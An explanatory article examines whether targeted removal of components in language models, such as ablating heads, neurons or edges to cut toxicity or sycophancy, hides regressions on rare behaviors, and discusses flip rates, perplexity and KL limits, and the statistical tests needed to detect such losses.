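# Do Targeted Component Removals in Language Models Hide Regressions on Rare Behaviors?

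## What does it mean to cut a behavior out of a language model?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or word fragment at a time. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers that are set during training. Nobody picks those numbers by hand, and models come out of training with behaviors their developers never wanted, such as repeating insults or agreeing with a user who is plainly wrong. The standard remedy is more training. Some researchers instead try targeted removal, in which they look for the few internal parts that support the unwanted behavior, switch those parts off, and leave the rest of the model alone.

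Researchers who publish a targeted removal usually report that the behavior weakened and that scores on standard tests barely changed. The steady scores are the main evidence that the removal was safe. But a test score measures only what the test covers, and a model can do many things that no common test covers. If the removed parts also supported one of those things, the loss could go unnoticed for a long time. Judging how likely that is requires some knowledge of what the parts are and how researchers pick them.

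### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024):

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

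Here $h_i^l$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention part adds, and $f_i^l$ is what its feed-forward part adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a probability for every possible next token. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which components affect one another across layers and positions.

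That design makes removal practical. Each component adds its own term to a sum, so a researcher can drop one term and the model still runs. Components in later layers then receive a different sum, and some partly make up for the missing term, an effect researchers call self-repair.

The attention part of a layer consists of attention heads. A head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted blend of information from them to the stream. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019) has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

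The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token position at a time. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) writes it as $W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$. The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ turns the stream $x$ into a longer list of intermediate numbers, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ transforms each one, and $W_{\text{down}}$ turns the result into a vector the layer can add to the stream. Each intermediate number is a neuron. Some papers, including this one, also call rows and columns of the attention matrices neurons, so neuron counts from different papers aren't always comparable.

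A weight is a single entry in one of these matrices and the smallest thing anyone can remove. Experts are much larger. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with several parallel networks, the experts, and a routing mechanism sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for any one token (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*).

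### Switching a part off

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the current input. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the ablation of attention heads to Michel and colleagues. In 2019, they set the outputs of heads in BERT, an early Google model, to zero and found that most of its 144 heads contributed little.

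Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the common ways to replace a component's output $A(x)$ on input $x$. Zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with $A(x')$, the output on another input $x'$ drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation also uses $A(x')$, but chooses $x'$ to match $x$ in everything except the detail under study.

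The choice of replacement value matters because setting an output to zero can itself disrupt the network. If a head's output always stays near some large value, zero is an input the later layers never received in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a variation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation: deletion, where useful information is lost, and spoofing, where the replacement value gives the rest of the network misleading information.

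They also measured how much of the damage from ablation is due to spoofing. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John", and searched for the constant replacement for each component that did the least damage. For the median component, that minimum was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation and 17.7% of the damage from resampling. On this task, most of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component therefore comes from using zero as the replacement.

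The size of the problem varies a lot with the setting. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to about 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation, but to between 18% and 27% with three kinds of resampling. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much smaller removal, in which only the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school mathematics problems were ablated. Zero ablation lowered the mathematics score by 40.6% and mean ablation by 36.3%, and both lowered general performance by 1.0%. Removing five random heads lowered the same mathematics score by about 6%, with a spread nearly as large as the effect. Without a matched random control like this, it is hard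 to tell whether a removal worked because of which parts were removed or just because something was removed.

Ablation in the strict sense happens while the model runs. Extra code replaces a component's output and leaves the stored weights unchanged. Pruning permanently sets stored weights to zero. The two are sometimes equivalent. For example, setting all of a head's output weights to zero has the same effect as zero-ablating the head on every input. Resample ablation has no permanent equivalent because it needs a second input on each run, and it is used mostly for measurement. Run-time interventions are easy to adjust, so a team can scale a component's output down by half, or scale it up.

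### Choosing what to remove

Three methods of selection are common, and a recent paper illustrates each.

An attribution score estimates what would happen if a given part were gone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, wanted to remove factual sycophancy, a model's habit of giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. For a single weight $w$ and a loss $\ell$ (a number that is high when the model finds a response unlikely), calculus gives a cheap estimate of how the loss changes when $w$ becomes zero:

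$$\Delta \ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

They averaged this over 512 sycophantic responses. A high average marks a weight whose removal should make such responses less likely. They then averaged the size of the change, ignoring its sign, over ordinary factual questions and instructions, and excluded the weights that scored highest on this second average. From the rest, they set the 1,000 weights with the highest first average to zero, about one in ten million of the weights available for pruning. The formula is a straight-line approximation and can be wrong about any particular weight, so the team used it only to select weights and measured all effects on the pruned model.

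A probe identifies components whose activity correlates with a behavior. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected true and made-up answers to trivia questions, recorded how much each feed-forward neuron contributed while the model produced each answer, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart, using a penalty that pushed most of its coefficients to zero. They called the neurons that kept a positive coefficient, fewer than one in a thousand, "hallucination neurons". They then multiplied these neurons' activity by a factor between 0 and 3 at run time to test what the neurons do.

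A weakness of this kind of penalty is that it tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group and drop its near-duplicates. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a follow-up, found this pattern. The selected neurons predict made-up answers, and suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random ones, but they represent larger correlated clusters, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets in the study. So a probe can find a good place to intervene without finding where the model produces the behavior, if there is such a place.

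To learn a mask, researchers freeze the model's weights, attach a number between 0 and 1 to each candidate component, and train only those numbers. They then remove the components whose numbers end near 0. Because the numbers are trained together, this method can find combinations of components that matter jointly, which scoring components one at a time may miss. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses this kind of mask to find attention heads that aren't needed for a chosen benchmark. Removing these heads sharply reduced how often the models recited training text word for word, while performance on the benchmark held steady or improved. Removing the same number of heads at random from GPT-2-XL reduced its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 61% to 20%. This control is convincing evidence that the choice of heads matters, but the steady benchmark score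 is weaker evidence that the removal is harmless, because the same benchmark guided the choice.

### Target sets and retain sets

All of these methods need a target set, which contains examples of what to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of what to keep. Researchers who work on "unlearning", which mostly means retraining a model to forget particular facts or texts, call the target set the "forget set". *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives the standard formulation, which is to start from the original weights and find new ones that make the model forget the targeted information while preserving its behavior on the retain set.

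Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the set of things to forget is finite, but nobody can list everything a model should retain. Any retain set is therefore a small sample, and it may make retention look better than it is. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model to forget the Challenger disaster, using a common method that raises the loss on the target set and lowers it on the retain set. Under an older style of evaluation, which tests retention on the same questions used in training, retained knowledge appeared to rise from 27.7% to 44.9%. But accuracy on new questions fell. It dropped from 44% to 0 for facts about the shuttle Challenger unrelated to the accident, from 36% to 6% for questions with the same form as the forbidden ones (such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished), and from 86% to 64% for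 general knowledge.

The choice of target set can itself cause unintended losses. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from reciting 50 particular songs and books, and built the target set by searching a large text collection for matching passages. With Llama-3.1-8B, one such set reduced the passages the model could recite by 28.9% for the works chosen for removal and by 51.2% for other works.

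Both studies retrained their models and removed no components, so their numbers don't carry over to pruning, but the dependence on the two sets does. Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights that appeared safe to remove, judging by ordinary factual questions and general instructions. Neither of their sets contained a model revising its answer because an expert or a reference work had corrected it, a behavior they held out for a separate test.

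### Twelve connections in GPT-2

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023), a short workshop paper on toxic language, is an early and unusually clear example of the whole procedure. It removes connections, a finer unit than heads or neurons. Each component's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so each term in the sum can be treated as a separate connection, or edge. This makes GPT-2 Small a graph with 158 nodes: the input, the output, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Every pair of nodes except heads in the same layer is joined by an edge, for a total of 11,611 edges. Cutting an edge stops one later component from receiving one earlier component's output, while all the others still receive it. No particular weight corresponds to such a cut, so it has to be made at run time.

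For a target set they took comments from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board that an automatic classifier rated as highly toxic. For a retain set they took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. Each edge got a mask value $w_e$ between 0 and 1. At $w_e = 1$ the later component receives the true output $v$ of the earlier one, at $w_e = 0$ it receives the ablated value $\mu$, and in between it receives the blend $w_e v + (1-w_e)\mu$. All values started at 1. Training then minimized

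$$\mathcal{L}(W, D_{\text{train}}) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(W, D_{\text{behavior}}) \;+\; \lambda(t)\,R(W)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss with mask $W$ in place. Minimizing the first term keeps the model good at web text. The minus sign on the next one rewards it for becoming bad at toxic text, with $\alpha = 0.2$ setting the exchange rate. $R$ is a penalty for cutting many edges, and its multiplier $\lambda(t)$ grew during training, so that the search would find some set of cuts that worked and then whittle it down. At the end they rounded every mask value to 0 or 1.

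Twelve edges remained cut. The table also shows a second mask, which used mean ablation and cut 84 edges, and a model that the team fine-tuned (retrained in the ordinary way) on the same trade-off without a mask. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, and lower loss means better prediction.

| | Original | 12 edges cut | 84 edges cut | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of output, all toxic prompts | 0.453 | 0.328 | 0.280 | 0.009 |
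| Toxicity of output, worst prompts | 0.944 | 0.567 | 0.441 | 0.008 |
| Loss on toxic text | 4.954 | 5.027 | 4.895 | 11.817 |
| Loss on web text | 4.264 | 4.280 | 4.180 | 4.240 |
| Loss on web text after a toxic passage | 4.617 | 4.623 | 4.515 | 7.402 |

The 12 cuts reduced average toxicity by more than a quarter and toxicity on the worst prompts by about 40%. Loss on ordinary web text rose by 0.016, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1.6% less probability on (geometric) average. That is a striking result for removing 12 of 11,611 edges, though most of the toxicity remained.

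Li and colleagues also state what counts as success, which few papers of this kind do. They define a behavior as a distribution of texts $D$ on which the model's loss is below some threshold $K$. Removing it means producing a new model whose loss is above $K$ on $D$ and no higher than before on *every* behavior $D'$ that shares no possible text with $D$. Read strictly, neither of their masks meets this definition. The model with 12 cuts is very slightly worse than the original on both kinds of web text, and the model with 84 cuts is slightly better than the original at predicting toxic text, when it was supposed to be worse.

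The word "every" is a bigger problem than these quibbles about small numbers. The team checked it on only two distributions, web text and web text that follows a toxic passage. They did not separately score computer code, French, dialogue in fiction, or news reports that quote a slur in order to condemn it. Web text surely contains some of each, but the team averaged it all into one score. Stopping at two is reasonable for a workshop paper with results its writers call preliminary, but the evidence still covers only two of the behaviors included in the definition.

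### Hidden regressions

The fine-tuned model in the table illustrates that gap. Its toxicity is almost zero and its loss on ordinary web text is lower than the original's, so it looks like the best model on those two measures. But when a toxic passage precedes the same kind of web text, the loss rises from 4.617 to 7.402, because the model has largely lost the ability to continue sensibly after toxic text. Li and colleagues found this because they suspected that this ability was at risk and tested for it.

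A hidden regression is a real loss of performance on some slice of inputs that doesn't show up in the reported metrics. A slice is any defined subset that can be scored separately. "Regression" comes from software engineering, where it means that an update broke something that used to work. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the idea to updates of language-processing models and measured regression by counting the test items that the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) notes that such losses can occur even while aggregate performance improves.

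The loss has to be larger than the measurement noise. Whether it is hidden depends on what the researchers reported, so the same damage can be a hidden regression in one paper and a documented side effect in another. A second, smaller experiment by Li and colleagues leaves open whether there was a hidden regression. They cut 400 of about 38,000 connections in a tiny image classifier so that it could no longer recognize the handwritten digit 3, and average accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. That drop could reflect a trivial loss of about two points on each of the nine digits or a loss of roughly 18 points on just one of them.

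### Rare in what sense?

Hidden regressions are most likely where a behavior is rare, but people use "rare" for quite different things.

A behavior can be rare in training, which affects how firmly the model learns it. Facts in web text follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a small fraction appear constantly and most hardly ever appear. Badhe and colleagues explain that a fact's expected effect on the model's weights during training is proportional to how often the fact occurs, so rare facts produce weak and irregular updates, which later training on more common material often overwrites.

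When a model loses an ability, its benchmark score is less likely to drop if the benchmark rarely tests that ability. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) broke the internal activity of a Llama model down into tens of thousands of labeled concepts and measured how strongly ten well-known benchmarks activated each one. English Premier League football, especially Manchester clubs, was among the best-covered concepts. The ten least covered included the concept that an assistant should maintain professional boundaries when asked to roleplay, and 314 concepts, about 1%, were missing altogether. The method can only detect gaps among concepts that the decomposition contains, so the true number may well be higher. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that less than 0.30% of the items in MixEval, a general-purpose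 benchmark, concern values or alignment, so a model could lose much of its safety behavior and keep its MixEval score.

A behavior can also be rare in use, which affects how soon anyone would encounter the damage. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Ordinary spot checks would find very few of these conversations, where a bad answer can do the most harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may look safe in a small trial and still produce dangerous output once it handles billions of requests.

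A behavior is often rare in one of these three senses but not in another. Conversations about suicide are rare in use, but OpenAI tests on more than a thousand deliberately difficult ones, so a regression there has a fair chance of showing up, at least at OpenAI. Amharic is scarce in training data and in most benchmarks, but common for the people who speak it. A removal that damaged a model's Amharic would barely change the usual scores, even though those users would encounter the damage every day.

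## Why can test scores hold steady while a rare behavior is lost?

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so a loss confined to a few of them can't move it much. If accuracy drops by $d$ on a share $s$ of the questions, and stays the same on the rest, the overall score drops by $s \times d$. Suppose a removal cuts a model's accuracy from 95% to 20% on 0.1% of a benchmark's questions. For practical purposes, the model has lost the ability those questions test, but its overall score falls by only 0.001 × 75, or 0.075 percentage points.

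That drop is well below the uncertainty in the score itself. The questions are a sample of all those the benchmark's makers could have asked, so an accuracy $p$ measured on $N$ of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a model that scores 70% on 14,000 questions, roughly the size of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the standard error is 0.39 points, five times the drop. The slice has 14 questions, of which the model used to get about 13 right and now gets about 3. This loss would move the score by two standard errors only if the slice made up about 1% of the benchmark, or if the benchmark grew to about 1.5 million questions with the slice's share unchanged.

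The loss is easy to detect with prompts that target the lost behavior. Testing the model on ten prompts from the slice before and after the removal would show a statistically significant difference more than nine times in ten. Dilution is therefore mostly a problem when evaluators don't know which prompts to write.

### Gains that cancel losses

Apart from dilution, an average score can hold steady because an edit also turns some wrong answers into right ones, which offsets losses elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from compression, where engineers try to make a model smaller or faster without targeting a particular behavior. They usually prune the model or quantize it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits (say 4 or 8 instead of 16).

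Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft Research India drew attention to the problem in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They compared compressed copies of Llama 2 and Yi chat models with the 16-bit originals, question by question, and counted a flip whenever an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven standard benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, a conservative 8-bit one, produced hardly any flips. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by about 40% on MMLU.

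Gains and losses nearly balance, even though damage should break more answers than it repairs, since a four-option question has three wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the top margin, the gap between the probabilities a model gives to its best and second-best options. A small disturbance can swap the two only if the margin is small, and margins tend to be smaller where models are wrong. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 on right answers and 0.434 on wrong ones. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed.

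With those rates, a model that starts at 60% would lose 3.0 points from right answers that changed. Wrong answers making up another 5.3 points would also change, and if half of them became correct, the model would gain back 2.6 points. The net loss would be 0.4 points, with 5.6% of answers switching between right and wrong. If only a third became correct, as random switching among the other options would predict, the net loss would be about 1.2 points. The gains and losses only roughly cancel, but the net change would still look negligible in a table of scores.

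Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern with methods that more closely resemble component removal. They dropped the last layers of a Llama 2 model one after another and, in a separate test, used Wanda to prune a growing share of its weights. In the early stages of both tests, MMLU accuracy barely changed while flips rose steadily. None of these edits targeted a behavior, so the flip rates don't apply to a removal of twelve connections or a thousand weights, but averages miss flips there for the same reason.

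A model can keep the same accuracy after an edit but answer different questions correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models both have accuracy $\alpha$, the share of questions that both answer correctly can lie anywhere between $\max(0,\,2\alpha-1)$ and $\alpha$. Two models at 60% accuracy might therefore both be right on only 20% of the questions. No sensible edit would produce so small an overlap, but accuracy alone can't rule it out.

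A more practical refinement comes from Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, who split flips into "drops" (right to wrong) and "leapfrogs" (wrong to right). If $v$ is the total number of flips on $N$ questions and $f$ is the fraction of them that are leapfrogs, then

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{v\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

When $f$ is one half, the second term is zero, however large $v$ is. The gains and losses can also be of different kinds. After a removal, a model could get ten more Amharic questions wrong and ten more American history questions right, and its score would be unchanged.

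Dutta and colleagues describe flips as only a warning that behavior has changed, which may or may not lead to visible damage in use. They had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 7.43 out of 10 to 7.02 after 4-bit quantization, although its accuracy on most benchmarks had held. But the 13-billion-weight model rose from 6.52 to 6.81 after the same quantization, which the team attributed to noise in GPT-4's grading. If so, noise could also account for part of the larger model's fall.

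### What perplexity and KL divergence miss

Researchers who edit models often report perplexity alongside benchmark accuracy, or instead of it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a body of text, and lower values mean better predictions. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, or equivalently, one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that came next.

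Perplexity is based on an average, so gains can cancel losses here too. If the probability of one correct token falls to a tenth of its value, a 26% rise in the probability of each of ten other correct tokens offsets the loss almost exactly. Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for each token of a Wikipedia text after quantization. The changes looked much like symmetric noise around zero, which leaves perplexity unchanged.

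KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) removes that difficulty. At each position in a text it compares the original model's probabilities $p$ for every possible next token $v$ with the edited model's probabilities $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a change at one position can't offset a change at another. Researchers then average over positions, which again dilutes rare changes. Suppose the original model is nearly certain of the next token and the edited model gives that token a probability of 0.7%. The divergence at that position is about 5, which is very large. If this happens at one position in 10,000, it adds only 0.0005 to the average. If the text never calls on the lost behavior, the loss adds nothing to the average.

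The best case for trusting a low average comes from *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026). It reports that six models disturbed by increasing amounts of noise all kept their original accuracy in reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval as long as the average divergence stayed below 0.01. This is useful evidence about broad abilities, but a limit of 0.01 still allows one position in 500 to go as badly wrong as in the example above. Noise is unlikely to concentrate its damage in so few positions because it affects the whole model, but a targeted removal of a handful of components might.

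Equal divergence can also come with very different changes in accuracy. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals, and counted a flip whenever the most likely next token changed, even if no answer changed. The number of flips per unit of average KL varied fourfold between models and texts, largely because a few tokens carry most of the divergence on some texts. Total variation, a simpler measure equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between $p$ and $q$, did much better, matching the flip rate almost one for one with a median ratio of 1.05. But even an accurate count of changed tokens is a poor guide to their effect on accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, two pruned copies of a Gemma model had the same divergence and nearly the same flip rate, but one had lost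 33.3 points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8.

Nikolić and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 28 quantized copies of a Qwen model and 41 of a Devstral model. Across all copies of each model, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither of them significant. KL still correlated with the number of flips in these copies, but not with whether the flips helped or hurt. The weak correlation with scores was partly built into the analysis, because the team set the boundary of the "close" group at a point where the correlation was no longer significant. When they redrew the group to include every copy that kept 99% of the original score, they got −0.07 and −0.23. That is reassuring, but with about 20 copies in each group, they could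 easily have missed a modest correlation. Most published removals aim for this region, where scores have hardly changed.

Another weakness of perplexity is that common words and patterns dominate ordinary text. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) applied four-bit rounding to the numbers that pass between a model's layers. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy on trivia questions, answered from memory, fell by 10–23%. They also replaced the rounding errors in a small Llama model with random noise of matched size. Perplexity was almost the same in both versions, at 8.84 with rounding and 8.94 with noise. Of the 777 questions the intact model had answered correctly, the rounded version got 227 wrong and the noisy version got 506 wrong.

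Perplexity is still useful because a large rise is good evidence of damage, but a small rise is poor evidence that a model is undamaged. In the same experiments, Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of settings for the same model, and the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more trivia in 33 of 34 cases. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) studies small models that could still write rare words after heavy quantization but could no longer define them. Perplexity and lost definitions rose together across its most heavily compressed models, but the paper also reports a twelvefold difference in lost definitions at the same perplexity signal.

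When two models are missing different kinds of parts, the one with better perplexity can be worse at a specific task. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares a model without 30% of its neurons, chosen for their small weights, with one without a random 30% of its attention heads. Their perplexities on simple children's stories were 75 and 140, respectively, compared with 11.5 for the intact model. But on the task of working out whether Mary or John receives the apple, the model missing neurons preferred the wrong name more than three times as strongly as the other. This shows that the two measures can disagree, but not that perplexity would have missed the damage, since both models' perplexities were far above the intact model's.

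### How many test cases does it take?

A team that knows which behavior is at risk can test it directly, but may still test too little. Suppose it gives an edited model 30 prompts about self-harm and gets 30 good answers. If the true failure rate is $\pi$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-\pi)^n$. The largest rate still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, written for early trials of medical treatments, gives the solution:

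$$\pi_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three. For 30 prompts it gives an upper limit of 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%), so 30 good answers out of 30 are compatible with a model that fails one time in ten. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* it also applies to subgroups such as age bands. A trial of 3,000 patients that included only 30 people over 80 therefore establishes very little about that age group, and a large benchmark likewise establishes very little about a slice with only 30 prompts.

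The rule also requires the prompts to be independent draws from the situations that matter, so thirty rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than thirty different questions.

Showing that an edit made failures more common is harder than putting a ceiling on them. Both rates are now uncertain, and the test has to tell them apart. The usual requirement is 80% power, meaning that a real difference would produce a significant result four times in five. For two separate samples of $n$ prompts each, with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a two-sided 5% test, the standard approximation is

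$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 prompts per model, while detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. Even with that many prompts, the second test would compare only about 24 failures with 47. Someone also has to grade all those answers, and a grader that wrongly marks even 1% of good answers as failures would produce ten times as many false failures as the original model produces real ones.

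A behavior can be rare in two ways, which call for different remedies. If a model completely loses an ability that few questions require, ten well-chosen prompts are enough to reveal the loss. But when a failure that was already rare on the relevant prompts becomes twice as common, detecting the change takes tens of thousands of those prompts. If the failure rate rises from about 0.1% to 0.2%, a model that handles a million such conversations will give about a thousand additional bad answers.

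### Comparing the same prompts before and after

The figure of 23,500 treats the two models as if they had answered unrelated sets of prompts. An edited model is a near copy of the original, though, and it costs nothing extra to give both the same prompts and compare the answers one by one. Here is an invented example with 10,000 prompts:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
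| **Original right** | 6,960 | 60 |
| **Original wrong** | 40 | 2,940 |

Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 70.0%. If the two models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.65 points, so a drop of 0.2 points would be well within sampling error. Each model would have to answer about 420,000 questions for the same drop to equal two standard errors.

The paired comparison sets aside the 9,900 prompts on which the models agree. If the edit did no net harm, each of the 100 flips was as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks whether the split is too lopsided for that. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, its statistic is

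$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{100} = 4$$

A value that high would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time, so the drop just passes the usual 5% threshold. An exact calculation from coin tosses gives 2.8% if only a surplus of losses counts as evidence, but 5.7%, which misses the threshold, if a surplus in either direction counts.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) propose the exact, losses-only version as a standard check on compressed models. They tried it on about 25,000 questions from six benchmarks. It clearly flagged a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost 0.79 points. It also flagged a compressed 70-billion-weight model that had lost 0.29 points, but with a p-value of 0.025, which is weak evidence in a study of more than a dozen models. They also recommend leaving out questions whose answers are unlikely to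 flip, because questions on which the original and compressed models agree don't help measure the difference between them.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed to detect an increase in rare failures. In the best case, where the edit causes new failures and repairs none, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 8,000 shared prompts instead of 23,500 for each model.

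But a paired test on a whole benchmark measures only the net change, so gains in one place can cancel losses in another. Kübler and colleagues added a test that finds the single benchmark with the clearest drop and corrects for having picked the worst. One lightly quantized Llama model lost 0.11 points over all the questions together, which the pooled test could not distinguish from chance ($p = 0.21$), but the worst-benchmark test gave $p = 0.014$. That result could also be luck, again because they tested so many models, but it is consistent with a real loss on one benchmark. Even this test can only find a loss in a group of questions that has already been separated from the rest, so the auditor has to choose the groups, and the test would miss a rare behavior scattered across six benchmarks.

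### Are flips just noise?

Kübler and colleagues also object to how Dutta and colleagues interpret their flips. They ran an unaltered Llama model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its scored answers flipped. Using different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. In theory, none of these changes should affect the output, but computers round their arithmetic, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap them. Two compressed versions of the model also had similar flip rates, but one flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy, while the other flipped 9.0% and was significantly worse.

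Some answers flip even without an edit, which rules out any fixed rule such as "more than 5% flips means damage". It is better to measure how many flips occur without an edit and count only those above that baseline. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision-making models, measures this baseline for its own model and cites other work that reports quantization effects only above it.

The objection doesn't establish that the remaining flips are harmless. Near-ties seem to explain flips from mild edits better than flips from severe ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of a very small model stored at different precisions. With gentle rounding, to 6 bits, the copies disagreed more where the model's confidence was low, as the near-tie account predicts. At 3 bits, they instead disagreed more where its confidence had been high.

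Sathyanarayanan and Xu have the most direct evidence. On 2,000 trivia questions, each of their four models, at its best four-bit setting, lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained only 44 to 58. Even 139 losses against 58 gains would be clearly significant under McNemar's test. They argue that noise alone would have produced more equal numbers, but random changes will also break more answers than they fix, because an open-ended trivia question has many wrong answers and only one right one. Their check on confidence is more persuasive. Among questions that a model had answered with similar confidence, it still lost 38–56% of those that none of the other three models knew, against 9–12% of those that all three knew, so confidence doesn't explain the difference. Random noise produced the same pattern, however, so a model can lose real knowledge even when the edit didn't damage anything specific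 to that knowledge.

A near-tie between two answers may be a sign that the model's ability is weak. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways and found that the margin of an intact model's answers helped predict which tasks failed first. When a near-tie flips, the change may be due to chance, or it may be the first visible step in losing a weak ability. A single changed answer isn't enough to tell which, but results on several new prompts of the same kind usually are.

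If most flips are noise, hidden losses are also harder to find. In the example from the start of this section, the model loses about 10 correct answers on a slice of 14 questions out of 14,000. If nothing else had changed, a paired comparison would show about ten losses and no gains. But at the lowest rerun rate that Kübler and colleagues measured, about 180 other answers would flip just from rerunning the same model. The gains and losses among those flips would typically differ by 13 or 14, which is more than the number of answers lost with the whole ability.

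## What do models lose first when they are compressed?

Compression research has the most evidence on what a network can lose while its scores barely change, and much of it builds on one study of image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked whether the small loss of accuracy from pruning is spread over all images or concentrated in a few.

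Two networks trained separately disagree on some images even without pruning. To separate the effect of pruning from this random variation, the team trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of pruning and compared the groups. Their largest test used ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero in stages during training, so the remaining weights can adjust.

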